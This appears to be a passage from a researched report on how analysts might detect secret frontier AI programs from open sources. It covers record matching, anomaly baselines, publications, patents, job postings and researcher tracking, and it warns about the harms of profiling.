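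Language models are good at comparing two records. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on records of people and companies from 293 sources, mostly sanctions lists and public registers. An older program, which scored features such as similar spelling and matching dates, found 99.4 percent of the true matches, but about one in six of the matches it reported was wrong. It rated two Pakistani men named Khalid Mehmood as almost certainly the same person, although they had different fathers and identity numbers. The program's F1, a score that reflects both missed and false matches, was 91.3 percent, while the best language model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0 percent.

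About 77 percent of the pairs in the collection were true matches, so a program that always answered "same" would have scored 87 percent. Only 0.4 percent of the names were in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script, although the language models had the most trouble matching names across scripts. Smith and colleagues also did not test deliberate evasion.

A program cannot compare every record with every other, so it first fetches likely candidates, such as names that share several letters. If it never fetches two names for the same company together, the next stage cannot match them, however accurate its comparisons are. However, *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains* (2026) found that better fetching only modestly improved the final grouping of company names in several languages, including names from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

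### What counts as unusual?

Once the records are in order, the program estimates a baseline, which is the number of papers, job postings or tenders each organization normally produces. It then scores how far the latest count is from that baseline.

Suppose an institute normally issues four AI tenders a quarter and now issues eleven. If tenders arrived independently of one another, chance alone would produce eleven or more in about one quarter out of 350. Software monitoring 2,000 such institutes would therefore flag five or six of them every quarter even if none had changed its behavior. The real number would be higher because tenders cluster, for instance before a budget deadline.

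Each organization also needs its own baseline. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in its test of AI agents that investigate break-ins at simulated companies. A login from abroad is suspicious for an employee who never travels but routine for a salesperson, and the agents could tell the two apart only by checking each person's role and habits. An order for AI processors likewise has to be judged against the buyer's role and history. New institutions are the hardest to judge because they have no history to compare with.

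### FUSE, an earlier attempt by US intelligence

The US government spent years on the related problem of spotting emerging technologies. IARPA (2011), which funds research for the US intelligence services, announced the program Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) in September 2011. FUSE was to scan papers and patents in English and Chinese and flag emerging technologies for analysts to examine. According to IARPA's public description of FUSE, the basic hypothesis is that an emerging technology leaves visible traces in the public literature.

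One of the funded teams published detailed results. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, tried to predict which of 5,923 technical terms would become more prominent after 2003. They had the full text of 3.8 million articles and basic records, such as titles, authors and citations, for 48 million. The program scored each term's actual growth with a simple formula:

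score = (1 − r/f) × (1 − 1/f)

Here r is the average number of articles a year that used the term up to 2003, and f is the same average up to the later year, with recent years weighted more heavily. Both averages come from three leading journals. If the average rises from 2 articles a year to 10, the first bracket is 0.8 and the second is 0.9, so the score is 0.72. The first bracket measures growth relative to the baseline, so terms from small fields can compete with terms from large ones. The second reduces the score of terms that are still very rare. "MicroRNA", which the system correctly picked as a rising term, scored 0.905 for 2007, while "rewiring" scored 0.145.

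The predictions were better than chance but too weak to rely on. Four years ahead, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.39, so the predictions accounted for about 15 percent of the variation. Among articles with full text, using the text alone instead of only the basic records raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.19 to 0.37.

FUSE was meant to find technologies that researchers were openly discussing more and more, so its formula gives a score of zero to any term whose use falls or stays the same. A system with this score would have missed the disappearance of fission papers in the 1940s.

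Researchers later used the ideas behind FUSE in other work. One version, in GTM Conference's *Looking to the Future* (2022), uses the first three of ten years of data as the baseline and requires a term to be new, persistent, growing and in use by a community of researchers. IARPA drew on FUSE for a later program that ran a large forecasting tournament, according to its *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*. CSET has its own system for following clusters of related papers, but its *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* says that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions and recommends that people and software work together.

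### Putting the records together

A single odd record seldom justifies much concern, so the software links records about the same organization and adds up their scores. If a physics institute orders processors, advertises for engineers who have worked on large training runs, and has three researchers stop publishing openly, it deserves more attention than an institute with only one of these signs.

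The danger is that the software counts one fact several times. An institute that wins an army contract may then post jobs and order equipment for it, and a newspaper may report the award. These four records have one cause, so software that treats them as independent will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence. Wrongly linking records does similar damage, since it can combine the harmless activities of three companies into one suspicious profile. Errors also accumulate in long chains of links. If each of five links is 90 percent reliable and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 59 percent of the time.

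### How well do AI agents investigate?

An AI agent is a language model that can search, open files and decide what to look at next, so it could in principle follow up an alert by itself. Tests from 2026 suggest that agents are useful for this but make many mistakes, though none involved a hidden AI program.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. Each question needed two to five linked look-ups. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder, and three times with them mixed in with many others.

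| Model | Correct, relevant documents only | Correct, full folder | Correct, full folder, five look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89.4% | 80.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 82.9% | 78.9% | 66.7% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.4% | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87.0% | 74.0% | 52.4% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 82.9% | 74.0% | 47.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 85.2% | 67.5% | 38.1% |

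The last column is based on only seven questions, and Sánchez later found that two of the 41 questions were defective and that some conclusions depended on the grading method. The general pattern is still plausible, and it matters here because tracing a contract winner through its subsidiaries to an owner takes a chain of look-ups. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

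The agents in the LEGION test had a different weakness, which was false positives. Amouyal and colleagues hid 74 types of attack among hundreds of thousands of ordinary events, some of which looked like attacks. The agents reported 82 to 88 percent of the addresses and other identifiers that belonged to the attack, but 28 to 39 percent of what they listed was wrong. Tripling the number of misleading events hardly changed this. Each agent also started from an alert that indicated roughly where to look, which somebody searching for an unknown program would not have.

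Error rates for open-source intelligence itself are scarce. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found more than twenty that named invented facts as a concern. Only one system had a measured rate of invented facts, 4 percent, under favorable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. Easy tests can also be misleading. GPT-4o scored 91 percent on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72 percent. But when another team had models do an analyst's actual work, none produced acceptable reports on complex attackers.

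### What the human reviewer does

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for checking it. For an alert about a possible AI program, the analyst would open the original document, confirm the names and amounts, and look for an ordinary explanation such as a new degree course or a delayed budget. These checks go much faster if the software attaches the exact passage that supports each claim, which Sánchez calls a receipt.

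People are an imperfect standard too. In a study by She and colleagues, two native speakers judged whether 80 pairs of papers had the same author. They agreed on 70 pairs and disagreed on four, and for the other six, one of the two could not tell. Reviewers also get tired, and after a hundred false alerts they may dismiss the next one too quickly.

A reviewer who sees only alerts will never learn what the software missed. Mixing in a random sample of rejected documents lets the reviewer estimate this. If the software rejected 100,000 tenders and the reviewer finds 2 relevant ones in a sample of 500, the software probably missed about 400, though with only two finds the true number could easily be half or twice that. This measures the recall of the document filter, but not how many hidden programs left no document to find.

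## What can research papers and patents show?

Papers are good evidence of what researchers at an institution can do and are willing to make public. Papers from China's military institutes have mostly shown scientists adapting AI models that other people built. None of the papers described below exposed a secret frontier program. Patents give reliable dates, but outsiders usually can't read them until 18 months after filing.

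### What authors disclose besides their results

Scientists normally name their employers in a paper, thank whoever paid for the work, and describe their equipment and data. Databases store details such as names, affiliations, funders and dates as metadata. Other useful details, such as the number of processors, are often only in the body of the paper.

A funder's name can reveal more than a paper's title. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a paper titled "Black-box attack method based on improved knowledge distillation". That paper's authors came from two PLA universities and an undisclosed PLA unit, and their funding came from a project on data security in the collection and circulation of military data.

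Even genuine affiliations can be hard to interpret. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), describes PLA Unit 96941, where one paper's authors worked, as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Writing about what appears to be the same paper, Cheung suggests that the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because the PLA gives that force all unit numbers beginning with 96. Both descriptions could be right, but they would lead an analyst to look in different places.

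Hardware details let an analyst estimate the size of an experiment. Suppose the authors of an invented paper write that they trained a model for 20 days on 256 of Nvidia's A100 processors. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training, and might reach 40 percent of that in practice. Twenty days is 1,728,000 seconds, so the total is:

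256 × 3.1 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 1,728,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10^22 operations

This is far more computing than many new ideas need for a first test, but less than a hundredth of what the largest training runs used in 2024. The estimate covers only the experiment in the paper. The institute may own many more processors, or it may have rented these for three weeks.

### Finding the AI papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", "GPT", "foundation model" and "transformer". They limited the search to authors at five AI companies and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers and research posts from January 2020 to March 2025, including material from company websites. "Transformer" also matches papers about electrical substations, and a paper on steering drones might contain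 none of the terms.

The choice of database can matter more than the choice of search terms. OpenAlex omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites, and it had none from Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, so Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work separately. An English-language search can also miss relevant papers, because many of the military papers that Cheung cites appeared in Chinese journals such as *Command Control & Simulation*.

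Joint papers also need a counting rule. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with half a paper. Without such a rule, a company could seem to publish more only because its staff had joined larger collaborations.

### What co-authorship says about a country's abilities

A large technical project needs people with different skills who can work together, and joint papers show who has done so. In 2012 Miray Kas and colleagues applied network analysis to nuclear research in *Analyzing Scientific Networks for Nuclear Capabilities Assessment*. In a co-authorship network, each scientist is a point, and a line joins two scientists who have written a paper together. Adding topics and employers shows where each skill is concentrated and which institutions connect the people who have it.

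The IAEA has used software of this kind. Regine Schuler, an analyst at the agency, said in a talk that the software extracts authors, titles and affiliations and looks for clusters of links in how scientific knowledge develops (Tabirian 2015: *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation*). *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (2023), a later article from a US national laboratory, puts more weight on how collaborations change over time.

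An analyst of AI programs would want to see how co-authorship changes over time. A country might have 40 specialists in connecting thousands of processors, all at a weather-forecasting center, and 60 specialists in training methods, all at universities. If the two groups have never written a paper together, the country has the skills but perhaps no team. If they then published ten joint papers within two years, each with a co-author from the same army institute, that would suggest somebody was assembling a team.

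The network shows ability, not intention, and in AI the ability is widespread. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that CSET found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general-purpose AI. That is far too many to investigate closely. The method also works best before secrecy begins, because a team that stops publishing adds no new links to the network.

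### What papers have revealed about Chinese military AI

Pomfret and Pang, two Reuters reporters, described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers adapted Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, using 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and meant it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company has few ways to enforce them once someone has downloaded the model.

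The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed models about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but their tests don't show that it was close to the frontier of the time. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) explains that they compared it with Vicuna-13B, another small model built on Llama, and that the 90 percent figure was a claim about Vicuna's general performance. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model trained on thousands of military dialogues will tend to use the expected vocabulary, so it can score well without reasoning any better.

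Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or how much computing power it had, and its developers did not say whether anyone was using it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments that developers use to train most such models. The paper was strong evidence that PLA researchers were adapting foreign AI, but no evidence of a secret frontier program, since adapting a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to build one.

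In another paper from the period, researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defense company, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In a simulation, this raised the score of their jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 percent. Cheung, who reports this result, mentions no test on an aircraft.

By 2026 attention had moved to distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including over 60 papers that Cheung had analyzed. According to AsiaOne, members of Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Some of the other papers were about shrinking a model to fit on a drone, which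 doesn't require an American model, so not all of the documents show copying from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cheung estimates that the papers appeared one to two years after the work was done, so they describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung therefore treats them as a minimum estimate of China's present abilities. That is reasonable for what researchers can do in a laboratory, but a published experiment does not show that the army has put the same capability into service.

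Anyone relying on such a review should check the papers themselves. Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as a case where hiding a model's origins was an explicit goal. But the paper's title and Cheung's own note concern federated learning, in which several parties train a model together, and the purpose was to hide one party's tampering with the model. Several of Cheung's notes also seem to be out of order. For example, the note for an experiment with commands hidden in pictures of tanks leads to a paper on watermarks.

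The largest recent review concerned nuclear weapons. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Buckley of The New York Times read more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former US officials. Many of China's nuclear missiles must survive a first strike for it to retaliate, and the Chinese researchers worry that AI will help American forces find them. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

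That figure is a Chinese estimate of what an American system might do, not evidence that such a system exists. The studies are more informative about Chinese fears, but *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) attributes the doubts about the arsenal to only some of the military researchers. Fear of American AI would give China a reason to start a secret program of its own, but just as good a reason to build more missile silos or to negotiate.

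### When a group publishes less than usual

Software can check thousands of research groups at once for the signal Flyorov noticed, which was missing papers. For example, it could flag a group that averages 12 papers a quarter and then publishes only 4.

If papers appear independently of one another at a steady rate, their number in each quarter follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average. The chance of 4 papers or fewer is the sum of the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4:

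P(4 or fewer) = e^(−12) × (1 + 12 + 12²/2 + 12³/6 + 12⁴/24) ≈ 0.0076

The chance of this is about 0.8 percent, or one quarter in 130. It would be striking for a single group that an analyst already had reason to suspect. But if the software monitors 2,000 similar groups, about 15 will look this quiet every quarter by chance.

Like tenders, papers come in clusters, for instance around conference deadlines. If the variance is 24, twice its value under the Poisson model, the chance of falsely flagging a group in a given quarter is about 3.8 percent under a negative binomial distribution (a standard model for uneven counts). The software would flag about 77 groups a quarter even if nothing unusual were happening in any of them.

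If the quarters are independent, waiting for a second quiet quarter greatly reduces the number of false alerts caused by chance, to about one every two years under the original Poisson model. It also adds three months to the delay from journal publication.

The test also misses a lot. Suppose a secret project takes a third of the group's researchers and its average falls from 12 papers a quarter to 8. The chance of seeing 4 or fewer in a given quarter is then only about 10 percent. Tracking individual researchers or topics would be more sensitive, since a group could still publish 12 papers a quarter after it stopped publishing on large training runs. But each extra series adds another chance of a false alert.

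### Why silence means less at an AI company

The calculation accounts only for chance. Many groups do publish less, and in AI the reason is often commercial. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. The start of such an embargo can cause two quiet quarters in a row without any secret program, and a two-quarter rule would treat that pattern as more serious.

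Most AI companies publish too little for a drop in their output to be noticeable. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues studied all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article from the newspaper China Science Daily. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers. Software that looks for researchers who publish less than before therefore has no earlier rate to compare with for nearly all of OpenAI's staff.

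The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their results, so it does not show that these companies disclose nothing. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, explained in 许's article that drug companies can patent what they publish, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. The usual cautionary example is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody paid Google for the idea.

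Counts from AI conferences support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also finds a fall in the industry-funded share after 2020, but suggests that companies were moving to cheaper and faster ways of publishing. Software that reads only conference papers would record such a move as a drop in publishing.

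Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, also sought significant control over what outside testers could publish about their models.

Some companies still publish a great deal. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks Alibaba second among companies by number of papers, behind Microsoft Research Asia, and finds that joint work between companies and universities has been growing since about 2017. If a company that publishes this much stopped publishing on one topic but continued on others, the gap would be worth investigating, although a new product could also explain it.

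### What patents show, and when

A patent gives its owner a temporary right to stop others from using an invention, in exchange for a public description of how it works. The description names the applicant and usually the inventors, so it can show who works together. It also has an official filing date, from which an analyst can tell years later that the applicant had the idea by that day, which most papers don't allow.

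The public has to wait for the description, and sometimes never gets it:

| Type of application | When the public can normally read it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary US application | 18 months after the earliest filing date |
| US application with a request not to publish | When the patent office grants the patent, and never if it refuses |
| US application under a secrecy order | Not until the order ends |
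| Ordinary Chinese invention application | 18 months after the earliest filing date, or sooner if the applicant asks |
| Chinese utility model, a short patent for the shape or structure of a product | When the patent office grants it, often within a year |
| Chinese national defense patent | Not until officials declassify it |

An American applicant that asks the patent office not to publish its application must certify that it will not seek a patent on the invention in any country that publishes applications after 18 months. This option suits a company that cares mainly about the American market. An applicant can also keep an application out of the public record by withdrawing it early enough.

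Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can issue a secrecy order to block publication of a patent application when a defense agency believes publication would harm national security, even if the inventor is a private citizen. Each order lasts a year, but the government can renew it. More than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. China's Patent Law also has separate rules for inventions that affect national security, and a special office handles defense patents. Both countries require a security check before someone can seek a foreign patent on an invention made at home.

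Most patent applications from the last 18 months are still unpublished, so every institution appears to have almost stopped filing recently. Software that compares this year's applications with last year's would flag nearly every institution. It should compare only periods for which publication is complete, though it will still miss secret applications.

Suppose an institute begins a project in January 2027 and applies for a patent a year later. The patent office would ordinarily publish the application in July 2029, two and a half years after the project began. The application would appear too late to serve as a warning, but it could help an analyst work out when a known program started or connect an inventor to an employer not listed on the inventor's profile. In China, however, inventors can ask the patent office not to publish their names.

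Patents that pass these filters show what the applicant wanted to protect and the state was willing to release. Calcalist reports that Reuters reviewed two years of Chinese patents, tenders and papers and found the PLA and its partners working on faster analysis of satellite and drone images, among other uses. This too is evidence of military adoption, though a patent is weaker evidence than a working system because an inventor can obtain one without building anything. Frontier training methods are also poor candidates for patents, because a company that published one could hardly tell whether a rival was using it inside a closed data center.

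## What can job postings and researchers' movements show?

A company that neither publishes nor patents its training methods still has to recruit people to develop them, and some of that recruiting happens in public. Job postings can show which skills an organization is looking for, and career records can show where people with those skills have gone. Analysts have learned a good deal about known AI companies from both sources, but neither is publicly known to have led to the discovery of a secret frontier program.

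### Reading a job posting

Labor-market data companies such as Lightcast copy postings from tens of thousands of websites, and their software sorts the text into standard fields. Suppose a US defense contractor advertises for a senior engineer in Huntsville, Alabama, who has an active Top Secret clearance and has trained AI models on at least 4,000 processors. Software might code this invented posting as follows:

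| Field | What the software records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Large-scale AI training | Employers copy fashionable terms from one another |
| Seniority | Senior | Job titles differ between companies |
| Place | Huntsville | The computers may be somewhere else |
| Clearance | Top Secret, so probably a government customer | The site may require it for unrelated work |

A job posting that asks for both a security clearance and experience training large models is more informative than one that asks for only one of them. Many contractors want cleared staff, and many AI companies want people who can train large models, but few employers want both in one person. The training experience also distinguishes a possible frontier project from ordinary military adoption, because an army that adapts a finished model needs cleared engineers too but seldom needs 4,000 processors.

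The number of job postings can differ from the number of jobs. Several recruiters may advertise the same job, so counting software compares employers, titles and wording to remove duplicates. A company may also fill thirty jobs from one posting that it keeps open, or leave a posting up with no intention of hiring anyone.

Job postings helped reveal Facebook's chip project before the company announced it. In April 2018, Bloomberg reported that Facebook was forming a team to design its own chips, citing job listings and people familiar with the matter. One listing was for a manager to build an organization for custom chips and the software that controls them. The listings did not include the project's budget, its schedule or the chips' purpose, and Bloomberg could not tell whether the chips would go into AI servers or consumer devices. The company, by then called Meta, announced its first in-house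 AI chip in May 2023, shortly after Reuters reported that it had abandoned an earlier design.

Facebook made little effort to hide the project, since its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, shared some of the listings on Twitter. An organization that wants to hide a project can recruit by word of mouth, or advertise for a "software engineer" and explain the work at the interview.

### Rebuilding a career

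Papers give a rough career history, because most of them name the author's employer. If a researcher's last paper from a Beijing university appeared in March 2024 and their first from an institute in Chengdu appeared in November 2025, software would place the move between those dates. The move may have happened earlier, since papers often come out after their authors have changed jobs. If the institute's work is secret, the researcher may publish nothing there, and the record would end with the Beijing paper.

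Professional profiles cover people who never publish, but those people choose what to list. LinkedIn, the largest such site, closed its job service in mainland China in 2023, so it is a poor guide to Chinese careers.

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, measured how well software can pick out specialists from LinkedIn profiles. Their aim was to estimate how many machine-learning researchers work at IT consultancies and might be available for AI safety work. Two people read 585 profiles and marked those of technical machine-learning researchers. Software using keywords and three language models then made the same judgment. It identified 79 percent of the researchers and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of everyone else, so it was about 10.7 times as likely to flag a researcher as anyone else (0.79 ÷ 0.074).

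That is a respectable result, but the researchers are very rare. The team estimated that about 1,100 of the 3.27 million employees at 403 consultancies were such researchers (80 percent interval roughly 250 to 3,200). If software with the same error rates judged every employee separately, it would correctly flag nearly 900 researchers and wrongly flag about 240,000 other people. Schons and colleagues instead used a statistical model to estimate each company's total. Such a model can allow for the expected errors but cannot identify which flagged people are researchers.

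The method also badly undercounted machine-learning research staff at one frontier company, putting the number at 9 among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. For Anthropic, the team had only keyword matches, with no language model used to read individual profiles, and it had calibrated the software on consultancies, which employ few such researchers. Software calibrated on ordinary employers could miss a hidden frontier team for the same reason.

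### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

Analysts can avoid some of these errors by starting from a list of names. The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied one when it listed the contributors to its models, including R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up all 223 authors of DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex. They found profiles for 211 authors and affiliations for 201. They then put each person's affiliations in order of date to trace moves between countries. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford research institute that published the study, updated it in June 2026:

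| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 | 80 |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with American experience had spent only one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train frontier researchers largely by itself. The update supports this, though the share of authors without a known affiliation had risen from 10 to 24 percent.

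Some of the careers look wrong, probably because OpenAlex merged DeepSeek's authors with namesakes. The list of American affiliations includes Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and ORCID, an organization that issues identity numbers to researchers. The study shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he earned his degrees at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China. It also places one author, Minghua Zhang, at Stony Brook University for more than a decade, where an atmospheric scientist of that name has long been a professor.

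Merging an author's record with that of a namesake abroad would create a false foreign career, so the true share of authors who never left China could be above 55 percent. It could also be lower, because a master's degree abroad that produced no papers would not appear in OpenAlex. The study's conclusion that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had suggested is less certain, because it relies on publication and citation counts, which mergers inflate. The comparison group, the people credited as authors on an OpenAI report, has a smaller share of Chinese names and so probably fewer mergers.

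The study examined a company that was already famous and had named its staff. An analyst looking for a hidden program would have to identify the team's members before tracing their careers.

### Ordinary moves and limits on travel

AI researchers often move between countries. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, describes a study of the 22,400 people who published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. About a third worked in a different country from where they earned their doctorate.

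Government policy can also move many people at once. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new Chinese visa for scientists and generous research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities, both in Beijing, lead a new ranking of where elite AI researchers work. They are obvious destinations for a specialist, so an arrival at either is hardly a sign of a hidden program.

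Since early 2026 some researchers have also needed permission to leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before traveling abroad. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) relays that report in *怕都跑去美國？* and adds that the policy is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of all restricted staff.

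A separate regulation, in effect since September 15, bars citizens from leaving if officials consider them a potential threat to national technology security, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Under one of its articles, people who endanger national security while abroad can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after they return, according to HRIC (2026), a weekly brief from the advocacy group Human Rights in China. This regulation targets conduct, whereas the approval requirement can apply to an engineer who has done nothing wrong.

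The travel limits show that Chinese officials regard these people's knowledge as valuable and fear losing it. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) quotes Bloomberg on one reason for the fear, Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese-founded AI company Manus, which Beijing forced Meta to undo. The limits do not imply that the restricted staff are working on a secret project. DeepSeek kept publishing papers with named authors while some of its staff were restricted, and China had long limited travel by executives of state companies and researchers in sensitive fields.

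For an analyst, the main effect of travel restrictions is to make a researcher's absence from foreign conferences a weaker sign of secret work. If a leading Chinese researcher stopped attending them in 2023, secret work was one possible reason, but in late 2026 a refused travel application is a more obvious one.

### Is the community small enough to watch?

The case for tracking people rests largely on estimates by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences. They believe the group critical to frontier development is much smaller, probably in the hundreds.

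The figure of 5,000 is partly a guess. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and got 2,708. They nearly doubled this to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little detail for their contributors to be counted. Contributor lists also include other kinds of staff. Of the 197 authors that Zegart and Johnston counted on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 30 labeled data and 17 worked in business or compliance.

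The estimate of hundreds has less support. The only source cited for it is a 2025 interview with David Luan, who led Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence. Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

Even if these figures are off by a factor of two, the workload is manageable. Suppose 15 percent of the people on a list change jobs each year. A list of 5,000 would then produce about 14 moves a week, few enough for one analyst to check. A list of 70,000 would produce about 200 a week, which software could sort for a small team.

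Keeping the list complete is harder. DeepSeek's author pool grew by more than half in just over a year, and many of China's elite AI specialists emerged only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to Bloomberg as quoted by InternetUA. A government could staff a secret project with strong graduates who have not yet published, or give its engineers false names. If a company moves fifty of its own engineers to a secret project, their employer stays the same and their profiles may not change.

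Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence community would notice most hidden AI programs with many researchers and AI chips, but they are less confident that it would notice small ones.

### When AI systems do the research

The argument from small numbers assumes that people do the work, which is becoming less true at the leading companies. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing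 code that serves models to users.

If AI did 26 percent of the work of a 150-person team and needed no supervision, 111 people could do the rest. If it did 90 percent, 15 people could. The actual reduction in staff is probably smaller at present, because supervision takes time and one task that AI cannot do may delay all the others. But a project that needed only 15 people could recruit all of them privately, and job postings and career records would probably not reveal it.

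A more automated project would leave more of its traces in computing. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so 150 people at that rate would use $360,000 worth a day. A secret program could hardly buy this AI use from a foreign company without exposing its work to the supplier, so it would need a capable model it could run itself and the chips to run it.

If AI systems take over routine engineering first, a secret project will still want experienced researchers to decide what to try, and these researchers might be the easiest people to recognize. Following a few hundred well-known researchers could therefore remain useful for some time after job postings for engineers stop providing much information.

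### The danger of profiling

Tracking individual researchers can do serious harm, as the US Justice Department's China Initiative showed. The department began this campaign against Chinese economic espionage in November 2018, and many of its cases came to involve scientists accused of hiding Chinese affiliations or funding. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted, although some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad, out of reach of US courts.

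One of the accused was Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. According to press reports from his trial, the FBI agent on the case had started with internet searches and a machine translation of a Chinese document. Hu spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no decisions based on prejudice, but that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

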